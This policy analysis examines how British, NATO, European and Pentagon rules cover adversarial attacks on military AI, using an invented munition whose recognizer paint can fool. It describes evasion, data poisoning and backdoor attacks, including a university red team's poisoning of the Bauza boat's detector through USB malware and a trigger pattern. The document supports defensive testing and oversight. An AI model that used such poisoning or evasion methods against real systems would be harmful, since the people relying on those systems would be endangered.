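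Under the policy's section on AI assurance, assurance must cover behavior outside the domain wherever such excursions are reasonably likely, and the ministry notes that an adversary may cause them. Projects must also consider whether the system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". The munition could fail safe by aborting its dive, or fail operational by handing control to an operator and carrying on. Neither option helps against paint that hides a truck, because the munition then has nothing to react to.

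### Why the risk owner sets the target

Paragraph 76 requires a target but gives no figure, and the ministry declines to provide a scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and risk owners, who are responsible for particular risks, must judge whether the evidence is good enough.

The main reason is that the same policy governs a chatbot for personnel questions and a munition with a warhead, and no single error rate would suit both. The ministry adds that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. A unit that fires six cheap munitions at a column can accept two misses, as long as paint on the targets does not make all six miss. The risk owner is better placed than a policy writer in London to know how many munitions the unit will fire and whether civilians use the road.

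Where AI replaces an older system or a human decision, the ministry suggests a comparison instead of an absolute figure. It calls this "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning that the AI should do at least as well overall. An enemy can upset this comparison. Suppose that an older munition, steered by a human operator, hits 70% of trucks whether or not they have paint on them, and that the new one hits 95% of plain trucks and 40% of painted ones. If a share p of trucks is painted, the two are equal when

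0.95(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.7,

which gives p = 5/11, or about 45%. Below that share the new munition is at least equivalent, and above it the old one is better. The enemy chooses p, so a comparison made before a war may not hold a month into it.

One objection to the risk-owner approach is that each project can set its own standard. Suppose one risk owner requires the munition to find 60% of painted trucks, shown at 80% confidence, and another requires 80% at 95% confidence. Testers can meet the first requirement with 4 painted trucks and the second with 14, both with no misses. A recognizer that finds 70% of painted trucks would pass the first test 24% of the time (0.7^4) and the second less than 1% (0.7^14). Both risk owners could say that their confidence was commensurate with the risk. A third could set a target for plain trucks only and rely on the written analysis for the rest.

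Testers also have discretion over how they count results. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, examined 37 British and EU documents on assurance and found that they leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. Its experiments also showed that excluding disputed questions raises a system's reported accuracy. The same could happen in weapons trials. If a munition finds 60 of 100 painted trucks, misses 25, and the judges disagree about the other 15, its score is 60% with the disputed flights included and 71% without them. The munition would meet a 70% target only if testers excluded those flights, so the risk owner would want to know which method the report used.

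The ministry can reasonably answer that a named person who has to accept a risk must think about it, whereas a project team may stop thinking once it clears a fixed mark. This approach depends on that person getting good evidence. Cockburn and Farrow's review of the difficulties in applying JSP 936, which PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarizes, lists the adequacy of evidence among eight problem areas. The ministry could keep the risk owner's discretion and still require each project to record its target, its counting rules and the attacker's abilities before testing.

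### Tailoring and approval

JSP 936 allows projects to depart from its requirements, a practice it calls tailoring. Paragraph 17 accepts that some AI applications may be unable to comply with some requirements, and paragraph 18 requires the project to assess and manage the extra risk. Read literally, tailoring is for cases where compliance is impossible, not just slow or expensive. But the paragraphs don't specify which official must approve it or which requirements a project may never drop. The waiver for urgent need in Directive 3000.09 has a narrower scope and needs the deputy secretary's signature.

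Teams must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by its impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who approves it. Uses with the highest rating go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Those with a "major" risk go to a body with a view of the whole of defense, such as the ministry's investment committee. Those with a "moderate" or "minor" risk stay with the service or organization that runs the project.

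The approval level depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are "in place and working as intended". If a team rates the risk that paint makes the weapon mistake a bus for a target as "severe", then adds a check by a human operator and lowers the rating to "moderate", the decision stays within the army. Only a test can show whether operators catch false targets under attack, but a project can skip the test and assume that they do. An untested control could therefore keep the decision from reaching the officials most likely to ask for the test.

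Under existing policy, AI "in kinetic effects" (physical force, such as a warhead) merits special attention. As worded, however, paragraph 90 requires a project to refer such a weapon to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's policy team for AI, only if the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. Britain has no automatic equivalent of the Pentagon's senior review, although the ethical risk of a munition that might hit civilians would be hard to rate as minor.

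The policy does better on stopping a weapon. If an AI system presents unacceptable ethical risks, such as severe harm that is already happening, the ministry requires its development or deployment to stop until people can manage the risk. Users must withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, pending a review. Projects must not adopt an AI system if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. These rules apply both before and after fielding, but people have to decide what is unacceptable, and they might never apply that label to a munition whose only fault is that it misses tanks.

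### The annual statements

Each main organization in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When an AI system passes from one organization to another, such as from its developers to the army, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. The policy therefore does well on the first of the five checks.

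The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarizes the first statements. Seventeen organizations had appointed a senior officer, and the ministry describes its progress as at "a formative stage". The summary does not mention adversarial attack or any test against it, and it states that the senior officers do not develop, test or certify AI systems. An organization could therefore submit a sound statement about its governance without testing any of its models against adversarial attack.

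All the statements identified the shortage of qualified people as a challenge, and the ministry ranks it as the most significant. The shortage weakens the risk-owner approach in particular, because a risk owner without specialist advice may not realize that the evidence on adversarial attack is poor.

### Defence Standards 00-055 and 00-056

The policy also relies on older engineering standards. The Ministry of Defence calls Defence Standard 00-055, which covers the safety of programmable elements, its primary standard for software. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for whole systems, which matters because a recognizer has an effect only as part of a munition. Projects must demonstrate compliance with both "where appropriate". According to the ministry, 00-055 so far addresses machine learning but no other kind of AI. It therefore covers the munition's recognizer, but a planning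 system built on hand-written rules might need additional safety requirements.

Defence Standard 00-056 defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable harm. Under this definition, a pattern that makes a bus look like a tank is clearly a safety problem. Paint that hides a tank may not be, although troops whom the tank later attacks would consider it one.

Paragraph 196 of JSP 936 requires projects to analyze security risks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, as early as practicable and include them in the relevant safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. If the munition's safety case claims that an operator will reject painted buses, the project has to support that claim, most naturally with a trial using painted buses. For attacks that misdirect a weapon, the safety case may therefore be a better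 way to get a test done than anything in the security section.

### Part 2 and the Practitioner's Handbook

In its November 2024 cover note, the ministry still promised to develop Part 2 "over the course of 2024". In the meantime it gave staff preliminary guidance, including a template for documenting models, an ethical risk framework and sets of assurance questions. Part 2 now includes at least a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources* lists it as unavailable to the public. The Knowledge Tree is a set of discussion cards produced with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. One card, *Principles into Practice*, warns of adversarial attacks that manipulate input data, but the cards are non-binding training material.

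The Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry technical guidance on AI, published its AI Practitioner's Handbook in early 2026. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes it as a guide for ministry teams and suppliers that covers an AI system's life cycle. Its templates include model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and system cards, which do the same for the model in its surroundings. The handbook also sets out the recommended assurance steps, the evidence needed and how to escalate problems to senior officers.

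Whittaker's account of the Handbook does not mention adversarial attack, but the templates could still help a team record any weaknesses it had found. A model card for the recognizer might record that a checkered pattern hides trucks from above 40 meters, and a system card might record whether a second sensor finds them anyway. The risk owner and any later project that wanted to reuse the model would then receive a description of the weakness in a standard form. When Whittaker wrote, the part of the Handbook on law, ethics and governance was unfinished. That part corresponds to the sections of JSP 936 that contain the performance targets, the threat analysis and the duty to report vulnerabilities, so guidance on those clauses may still come.

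### What has changed since 2024

The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It expects future editions to draw on a NATO board's work on a certification standard for responsible AI.

Other plans may overtake the review. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to staff from the defense secretary and senior leaders, calls for much faster adoption and sets up a task force whose work includes swarms of AI-enabled drones. It promises to set a new strategic approach to AI and develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework, but does not mention JSP 936. It also commits the ministry to work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier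 for any task". Such a service could test a recognizer against digital attacks within days, which few project teams could do alone, but it would not replace physical tests with painted trucks on a range.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that Britain's buying system was never designed for AI, which depends on rights to data and models and can drift after delivery. JSP 936 only advises teams to consider access to data and algorithms when they write contracts, whereas the Pentagon's manuals require contracts to give testers the training data. A risk owner without access to the supplier's model can't have it tested against the strongest kind of attack.

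Parliament has examined military AI more broadly, through a House of Lords committee report on AI in weapon systems and a House of Commons report on AI skills and capacity in defense. The government replied to both. Under JSP 936, senior leaders' records of their risk decisions are meant to assure ministers, "and thereby" Parliament, that the use of AI is safe. But the published summary of the annual statements contains no test results, so members have little evidence with which to challenge a minister about a particular weakness. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to invest in mandatory testing and to be open about how it implements its policies. They note that the government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

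## NATO's AI principles and European defense papers

NATO publishes principles for military AI and coordinates test ranges, but its members write the requirements for their own weapons and decide whether the weapons meet them. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan (NATO, 2025), which allied leaders endorsed in June 2025, acknowledges that members develop military capabilities almost entirely on their own. The plan offers them recommendations, best practices and shared objectives, but leaves implementation to them.

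NATO has more authority over its own headquarters, commands and agencies, which it calls the NATO Enterprise. It also issues standards. Under its rules, the covering document for each standard is either a STANAG, an agreement that members undertake to implement, or a STANREC, a recommendation. NATO (2026) describes the alliance as a "standard setter" and a "requirements setter" in its work with the defense industry. Still, if a contractor built the invented munition for the Dutch army, a Dutch official would decide whether it had to find painted trucks.

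### The 2021 strategy

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, contains six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Members commit to following them in the AI they develop or consider for deployment. The principles do not supersede national obligations. NATO treats them as a baseline because some members already had their own principles.

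Under NATO's reliability principle, an AI application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its safety, security and robustness are subject to testing within those use cases throughout its life. The Pentagon's "reliable" principle is nearly the same but lists "effectiveness" instead of "robustness". Robustness is slightly more relevant to adversarial testing, but a program can still define the use case so narrowly that it excludes trucks painted to fool the system.

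The strategy's section on interference is more direct. NATO expects hostile states and other groups to exploit defects or limitations in allied AI, and says that it and its members "should" develop security certification requirements, such as "specific threat analysis frameworks" and security audits for "stress-testing". But the strategy sets no deadline and doesn't assign the work to a particular office. As with the Pentagon's Toolkit, a conventional software review might be enough to comply.

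A year later, NATO applied the same principles to autonomous systems that use AI. Its Autonomy Implementation Plan of October 2022 calls for protection against "interference and deception in our systems". "Deception" describes a painted truck well, since an enemy can deceive a munition's camera without touching the munition. The plan does not specify a test for deception.

### What the 2024 revision added and dropped

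Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) says its passages on testing are much more detailed and directive than the brief suggestions of 2021. That description fits the passages on test facilities. NATO now wants the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using test centers affiliated with its innovation accelerator, DIANA. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), DIANA's network grew to 182 test centers in March 2024. The strategy also calls for allied facilities that can determine whether an AI application is safe to use and consistent with NATO's AI principles, and for a baseline recommendation of best practices in testing and certification.

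NATO's revised AI strategy is weaker on deliberate attack than the 2021 original. It drops the original's threat analysis frameworks and stress-testing audits, and its section on "minimising adversarial interference" covers international norms, disinformation and strategic foresight. It calls for test facilities to work under varied "technological, procedural and operational conditions", which could include an enemy but need not. NATO presents the two strategies together, so the 2021 recommendation probably stands, but a test planner who read only the revision would not know about it.

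### The certification standard

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for turning the principles into checks. Defense ministers established it in October 2022, with one nominee from each member country. NATO's founding text for the board lists a certification standard for responsible AI among its main products. NATO (2023) announced that the board had started work on the standard on February 7, 2023, and would finish it by the end of that year.

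NATO does not appear to have published the standard by early December 2026, almost three years after that date. Nguyen (2024) listed the board's tasks in a slide deck from NATO headquarters, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, without mentioning a finished standard. The timeline on NATO's innovation page, which was updated on November 30, 2026, includes the start of the work but no completion. The British Ministry of Defence expected to draw on the standard in future editions of JSP 936 and is presumably still waiting for it.

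Certification under a finished standard might reveal little about whether a weapon can recognize painted vehicles, because the board's founding text specifies a "process standard", which certifies how a team works instead of what its system achieves. The munition's developers could earn a certificate by keeping good records, writing a threat analysis and holding every required review, even if the recognizer missed nine out of ten painted trucks. A process standard would be useful if the process included an independent red team and a written threat model. NATO's science network, the Science and Technology Organization, has more than 6,000 active scientists who could help specify both.

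The standard would also bind few weapons buyers. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it "once issued", but members could choose whether to use it. Until then, project owners within NATO periodically assess their own adherence to the principles. The board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption of AI, and a project manager could cite that phrase to oppose a compulsory attack test.

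### Innovation badges

NATO's newer scheme is quicker and more practical. Under its 2025 action plan, NATO will award Innovation Badges to new products that have done well in its test centers, ranges or exercises. It aims to get new technology into members' forces generally within 24 months, including about 12 months for testing and integration, and asks members to accept more risk in the process.

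UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* describes the badge as an assurance mark rather than a formal certificate, because NATO considers a fixed pass-or-fail standard too slow. The badge rates a system from one to ten on each of several uses, starting with counter-drone tasks such as protecting a convoy or a perimeter. The same publication's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* reports that 17 companies tested drones and counter-drone systems in the first test campaign at the Latvian range in March 2026. NATO planned to award the first badges by September.

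A score from one to ten is closer to a pass mark than anything in NATO's strategies. But, like an overall recall figure, it depends on how many of the test targets are painted to fool the system. A counter-drone system that detects 90% of ordinary drones and 30% of those painted to fool its camera would detect 84% overall if one drone in ten were painted, and 60% if half were. A buyer who saw only the score could not tell what share of the test targets had been painted.

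ASDNews' *New NATO innovation range starts counterdrone technology testing* (2026) lists five pilot ranges with separate specialties, including a drone range in Latvia that can test electronic warfare and a cyber range in Estonia. Attacks on a recognizer don't fit neatly into either specialty, but the Latvian range would suit them better because its crews already fly real drones outdoors and could test paint and jamming on the same day.

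### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Union's European Defence Agency has written about adversarial attack in more detail than NATO has in its strategies. Experts from industry, research institutes and defense ministries wrote the agency's 2025 white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. The paper is non-binding and offers "food for thought" that ministries may use as a reference for future research.

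The European Defence Agency's risk annex divides attacks into evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks. The "oracle" class largely matches NIST's privacy attacks. For each class, the agency lists the damage, the properties to measure and some ways to reduce the risk.

| Attack | Damage | Properties to measure | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Wrong classifications that a human finds hard to understand | Explainability, reliability | Monitor the deployed model; add correctly labeled manipulated data to the training set; specify the threat model and build in defenses |
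| Poisoning | More wrong classifications in service | Explainability, reliability | Verify where data came from; find and remove malicious samples |
| Oracle | The enemy may be able to degrade performance at a time of its choosing | Robustness, testability, transparency, resilience | Monitor the deployed model; look for injected data; update more often; specify the threat model and build in defenses |

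Asking teams to specify a threat model is good advice, and neither NATO strategy goes beyond a general reference to threat analysis. The annex is less helpful on the test itself. Its general list of measures includes testing with artificially altered data, but the corresponding measure for evasion covers training. The white paper defines robustness as keeping up the intended level of performance "under any circumstances". The annex lists it as a property to measure for oracle attacks but not for evasion, where it matters most. A team that followed the table could measure how consistently the munition finds trucks and how well engineers can explain its output, without measuring how far paint reduces its performance.

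The annex also describes evasion as small changes that leave the input looking normal to a human. A computed pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage might fit that description, but a truck with bold zebra stripes looks odd. Teams that took the description literally would leave such stripes, which Russian forces already use, out of their tests.

The white paper divides testing into six phases, from defining requirements, through simulation and field trials, to a final validation before deployment. The stated objectives of these phases do not mention an enemy. The final phase is meant to confirm that a system meets all its safety and performance requirements, so, as under the Pentagon's directive, attack testing depends on whether the requirements include it.

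The paper is inconsistent about how soon the problem will arise. One section describes a scenario in which an enemy covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, so that the recognizer on a fighter aircraft no longer detects them. The developers would have to retrain it before the next day's mission, with no time to repeat the full qualification, and the white paper concludes that authorities will have to invent a faster procedure. A later section calls painting tanks pink "a very remote concern" because military AI still lacks basic abilities such as driving across country without GPS. That may be a sensible priority for a vehicle that cannot yet reach its destination, but the munition already finds trucks, so an enemy already has a reason to paint them.

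The European Defence Agency lists 56 standards relevant to trustworthy AI. None is a NATO standard, though the agency's white paper names NATO standards among those European engineers commonly use for military systems. The white paper's definition of governability repeats NATO's principle almost word for word.

### When one ally relies on another's tests

If the Netherlands has tested the munition and Norway wants to buy it, NATO's action plan encourages Norway to rely on the Dutch work. The plan calls for members to speed up voluntary recognition of each other's certification standards, and for a partnership in which they could buy a product that another member had selected competitively, without holding a new competition. According to UK Defence Journal, the badge should likewise let a country buy a tested product without starting its own evaluation from scratch. The aim is reasonable,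 because repeated national trials take time and a small company may not be able to afford them.

The Dutch report states that the munition found 90% of painted trucks. Norway needs to know how it would do against the attacks that Norway expects. Let q be the share of those attacks that the Dutch red team covered. On the rest, the munition might find every truck or none, so the share it finds overall lies between

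0.9q and 0.9q + (1 − q).

If the Dutch tests covered half of the attacks, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. To be sure of finding 80%, Norway would need the tests to have covered at least 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, of the attacks. It cannot estimate that share without knowing what the Dutch red team tried, so the 90% figure alone is almost useless to it.

The Dutch have good reasons not to share a full threat model, which would reveal the patterns that come closest to defeating the munition and perhaps what Dutch intelligence knows about the enemy. But they could release the type of attack, the attacker's knowledge and the number of patterns tried, while withholding the patterns themselves. NIST's numbered index of attacks would give both countries the same terms. When one NATO range tests a system, observers from the others already take part to keep the methods consistent, and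 the same practice could work here. A Norwegian observer could watch the attack tests and judge how demanding they were, even if the patterns never left the Dutch range.

Norway could also run its own cheap check by painting ten trucks, each in a different pattern that the Dutch had not seen. If the 90% figure held for these patterns, the munition would find six or fewer of the trucks only about 1% of the time. If it found only half of such trucks on average, it would find six or fewer about 83% of the time. Ten trucks are too few to show that the munition is good enough, but they would usually reveal a drop that large from the Dutch result.

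Relying on one country's tests also makes a serious weakness more likely to go unnoticed, which the plan does not mention. If each national red team has a 40% chance of finding such a weakness, and five countries test the munition independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. If four of them instead accept the fifth's result, the chance drops to 40%, and any weakness it misses will be in all five armies' munitions. Real red teams share methods, so the gain from five would be smaller but would not disappear.

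The United States is the most important weapons seller for European countries. ICDS, an Estonian research institute, argues in *Europeanising NATO* (2026) that Europeans assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would keep to the shared principles, and that US policy has since moved toward speed and away from regulation. The assumption may have been safer than it looks for adversarial attack, because the Pentagon's operational test manual still requires evasion testing, while NATO's strategies do not. The bigger problem for buyers is that they may never see the results. In late 2024 the Pentagon was preparing guides to responsible AI for allies as well as its own staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* (2024). A shared set of questions would help buyers ask about attack tests, though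 a seller could still decline to answer.

The European Defence Agency's white paper suggests that a buyer with less information might still accept AI from outside Europe if an independent monitor could detect unintended behavior, including behavior an attacker triggered through a hidden vulnerability. For the munition, the monitor could be a second recognizer that a European laboratory trained on its own images. If the American model detected nothing and the European one detected a truck, the munition could circle again or alert an operator. This would work best against a backdoor in the American model, which the European model would be unlikely to share. It would work less well against paint, since a pattern that fools one recognizer sometimes fools others. A small munition may also lack the computing power to run both models.

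Updates make any of these arrangements harder to maintain. A badge applies to the configuration the range tested, and significant changes make it less valid. UK Defence Journal reports that NATO and its members were still negotiating which changes count as significant. If the Dutch retrained the recognizer overnight because the enemy had changed its paint, Norway would have to choose between the old model, with its known weakness, and a new one that neither country had properly tested against attack. Norway's purchase contract could require the seller to test every new version against both countries' collections of patterns and report the results before Norway installs it.

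## What is known about testing in practice

Since December 9, 2024, Manual 5000.101 has required Pentagon programs to include evasion in their survivability and lethality testing of AI-enabled weapons. There is little public evidence of how programs do this. The Pentagon's test reports discuss AI mostly in general terms, and one of the few detailed accounts of an attack on a real military platform's AI comes from university researchers who worked with an experimental boat.

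Testers may not be attacking the models, or they may be keeping the results secret. If they aren't attacking the models, troops could go to war with a weakness that nobody on their side knows about. If they are keeping the results secret, the troops may be better off, but Congress and allied buyers cannot check.

### The operational test office's annual reports

In its annual report to Congress for fiscal year 2024, which ended before the evasion requirement existed, the operational test office (DOT&E) listed the AI manual among five it had yet to publish (*Executive Summary*). Bertuca (2025) reports in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the office acknowledged testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies, including AI. The office expected the new manuals to help.

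The requirement was in force for most of fiscal 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates testing as adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings include a lack of operational testing before early fielding, unrealistic range conditions, and test versions that differed from the fielded ones. Any of these could also undermine an evasion test, for instance if developers compressed the recognizer after the trial.

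The office judged 6 of 12 systems survivable and attributed the failures mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. It also compared how often testers used three categories of non-kinetic threats: cyber; electromagnetic; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Attacks on AI models have no category of their own, so the totals do not show whether any program tested evasion attacks.

Paint that hides a truck would mainly affect a weapon's effectiveness. The office found 4 of 11 systems effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years, although chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in five. It attributes poor ratings partly to weak performance against intended targets in some conditions, which could describe a munition that missed painted trucks or one that missed trucks in fog.

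DOT&E comes closest to the problem of painted trucks in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, where it requests enough movable replicas of enemy air-defense vehicles for test ranges, with accurate coatings and "camouflage, concealment, and decoy items typical of those employed by threat operators". An evasion test on a range needs replicas like these, and the request suggests that ranges have too few. "Typical" would cover Russia's striped trucks, but probably not a computed pattern that no army has used yet.

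The most direct evidence is the title of a report, "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability", which the office wrote for the Senate Armed Services Committee and lists as complete. The office does not appear to have published the report.

### Tests that nobody did and tests that nobody published

Military Aerospace's *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* describes DARPA's notice for the SABER program, in which DARPA warned that there was no "known reported" system for assessing the vulnerabilities of fielded military AI. That wording does not rule out secret work. DARPA had a reason to emphasize the gap because it was making the case for a new program, but it was well placed to know whether the gap was real.

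Silence in public documents is weak evidence that programs skip the test. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a given program has tested evasion. If the Pentagon publicly mentioned 80% of such tests, finding no mention would lower the chance to about 17%:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.6.

If the Pentagon mentioned only 10% of such tests, its silence would lower the chance that they take place only from 50% to 47% (0.45 / 0.95). A disclosure rate this low is probably closer to the truth than a high one, because the Pentagon has an obvious reason to classify a pattern that defeats a weapon. But officials still have no grounds for asking outsiders to assume that the tests take place.

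Outsiders now have less information about testing. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports that the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on July 30, 2026. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official told Federal News Network that the department did this because foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities.

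The concern is serious because a collection of reports could help an enemy decide which weapons' recognizers to study for adversarial attack. But removing the reports did little to address it. POGO found the files still at their old addresses on August 17, where a foreign intelligence service could presumably find them. Federal law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version without limits on distribution, and POGO argues that another statute requires the Pentagon to post it online. A summary of an attack test that omits the patterns themselves, like those allies could exchange, would satisfy the law and address the concern.

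### A red team and an uncrewed boat

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, tested the AI on Bauza, an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates as an experimental platform of the Royal Navy. Bauza is not a weapon, but it carries sensors that support anti-submarine warfare. An operator ashore controls it over a satellite link. If the link fails, an AI module can take over, using a camera and an object detector. Like the munition, the boat then depends on its detector, continuing its mission if the detector finds nothing and stopping if it finds something.

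The team first agreed on the scope and rules with the system's owner. It then gathered information from staff, internal documents and public sources, built a threat model, and chose attacks to try. The method also includes ranking attacks by ease, value to the attacker and effects, then reporting the results and testing again after any fixes. The researchers found no defenses against adversarial attack, no checks on incoming images and no other type of sensor to back up the camera. They also found no policy or risk assessment covering such attacks.

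For the poisoning attack, a USB device that imitated a keyboard ran malware on a computer holding the training data. The malware added a multicolored pattern to images of vessels and changed their labels. It also altered the validation images, so the usual accuracy checks would not reveal the problem. The resulting model behaved normally until a vessel displaying a printed copy of the pattern came into view. The model then misclassified the vessel, and the boat ran into it.

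Walter and colleagues ran the riskier tests on a much smaller boat with an identical AI model, and kept manual control of the throttle. Bright patterns worked from farther away than marine camouflage, as did larger patterns than smaller ones. The position of the sun affected the results. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the detector and the attack.

The exercise shows that a small team can attack the AI of a working military platform outdoors without endangering anyone. It is weaker evidence about how vulnerable fielded weapons are, because Bauza's module was a prototype without defenses and the team had the owner's cooperation. The researchers also left a systematic measurement of patch size, sunlight and sea conditions to later work, so a weapons buyer can't learn from their account how often the poisoning attack would succeed. The exercise was unusually open,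 but the researchers withheld some details to protect confidential information.

### Two reviews of Pentagon testing

The National Academies' 2023 review of Air Force testing relied partly on presentations by the service's own test leaders. It found no standard and repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI. The few examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, had added AI to systems already in the field, outside the ordinary acquisition process. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E."

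A National Academies committee judged in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that most adversarial attacks would probably begin with a break-in to a network or computer, and it recommended strong cyber defenses as the first protection. But it warned that an enemy could still use camouflage, concealment or deception against a well-protected system. Testing against requirements would reveal such an attack only if it pushed performance below the required level.

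The committee considered it intractable to test a model against every possible backdoor trigger. It suggested that testers simulate a backdoor attack and check whether a monitor on the system detects the model's failure. For the munition, they could plant a trigger in a copy of the recognizer, fly it past trucks that carry the trigger, and see whether a second sensor or the operator raised an alarm. This would measure how well the munition could cope with a backdoor, though it would not find one planted by an enemy.

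The review is now mainly of historical interest because the operational test office's AI manual and the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing have since given programs a written process. The shortage of trained people continued at least until the fiscal 2024 annual report, which listed expertise among the things testers lacked.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has less on deliberate attack. Its main recommendations mention sharing "adversarial threat models" as part of a common set of simulation tools. The phrase seems to mean simulated enemy forces and equipment, not the kind of threat model an attack test needs.

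Two of CNAS's other recommendations would still help with attack tests. CNAS wants contracts to require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI". A red team can't plan an attack on a recognizer it doesn't know about. CNAS also wants test safety rules to reflect the lower risk to human life when a system has no crew. A range might then allow munitions with inert warheads to dive onto painted trucks, instead of filming the trucks from a single height.

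### Fewer people to check the tests

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut from 94 staff, including 82 civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid fielding of the best systems. The order is expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

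The office has since regained some of the posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian positions by area. The totals in the last row are sums of its figures.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
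| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

In an August letter to Hegseth released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross gave the original number of civilian posts as 126, citing GAO's briefing slides. The sources probably count different things, but by all of these figures the order removed more than 60% of the civilians.

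Cyber assessment has regained nearly all its posts, but the air and land areas had 11 between them in January 2026, down from 33 before the order. One of those two areas would probably oversee a munition that attacks trucks.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. In the four warfare areas, the number of programs per post still rose from about 4.3 to 6.2, though this is a rough measure because not every post involves overseeing programs. The list is shorter partly because some entries were merged, so not every program missing from it lost the office's oversight. For programs that did, the official in charge of their main decisions now approves the test plan instead.

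Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in areas where they lacked expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their heavier workload may have made their assessment more negative, and GAO acknowledges that the reorganization streamlined some processes. But there is little analysis supporting the reorganization. Warren and Norcross write that, as of May 2026, the department had not justified it or delivered the analysis of its effects that Congress required.

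For evasion tests, expertise matters more than the number of staff. Manual 5000.101 lets a program choose the attack patterns and how much the attacker knows, so the rigor of the test depends on the person who approves the plan. An official who knows machine learning would ask why the contractor's attack used random patterns, while one covering six programs, most of them outside their specialty, might check only that the plan mentions evasion. The office reports that quantifying the risk of AI-enabled systems requires people skilled in software integration and data analytics, and it plans to study which expertise the department's test workforce lacks after the recent cuts.

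The reorganization also ended support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the department's raw test data. Warren and Norcross, again citing GAO, report that officials lost access to the data for about two months. Without past results, an official would find it hard to tell whether a contractor's claimed attack success rate was plausible.

### Pressure for speed, and from Congress

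Some weapons never reach the office's list. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to Warren and Norcross. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests, though this does not establish that any service has done so. A cheap AI-enabled drone would be a natural candidate for the route.

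The department's January 2026 AI strategy memorandum adds a power to waive requirements. Officials cannot waive requirements that Congress has written into law, such as operational testing of major weapons before mass production. The evasion requirement comes from a manual, so it is easier to waive. It could also change without a waiver, because the operational test office plans to "reexamine and overhaul" its policy, guidance and manuals to support faster acquisition.

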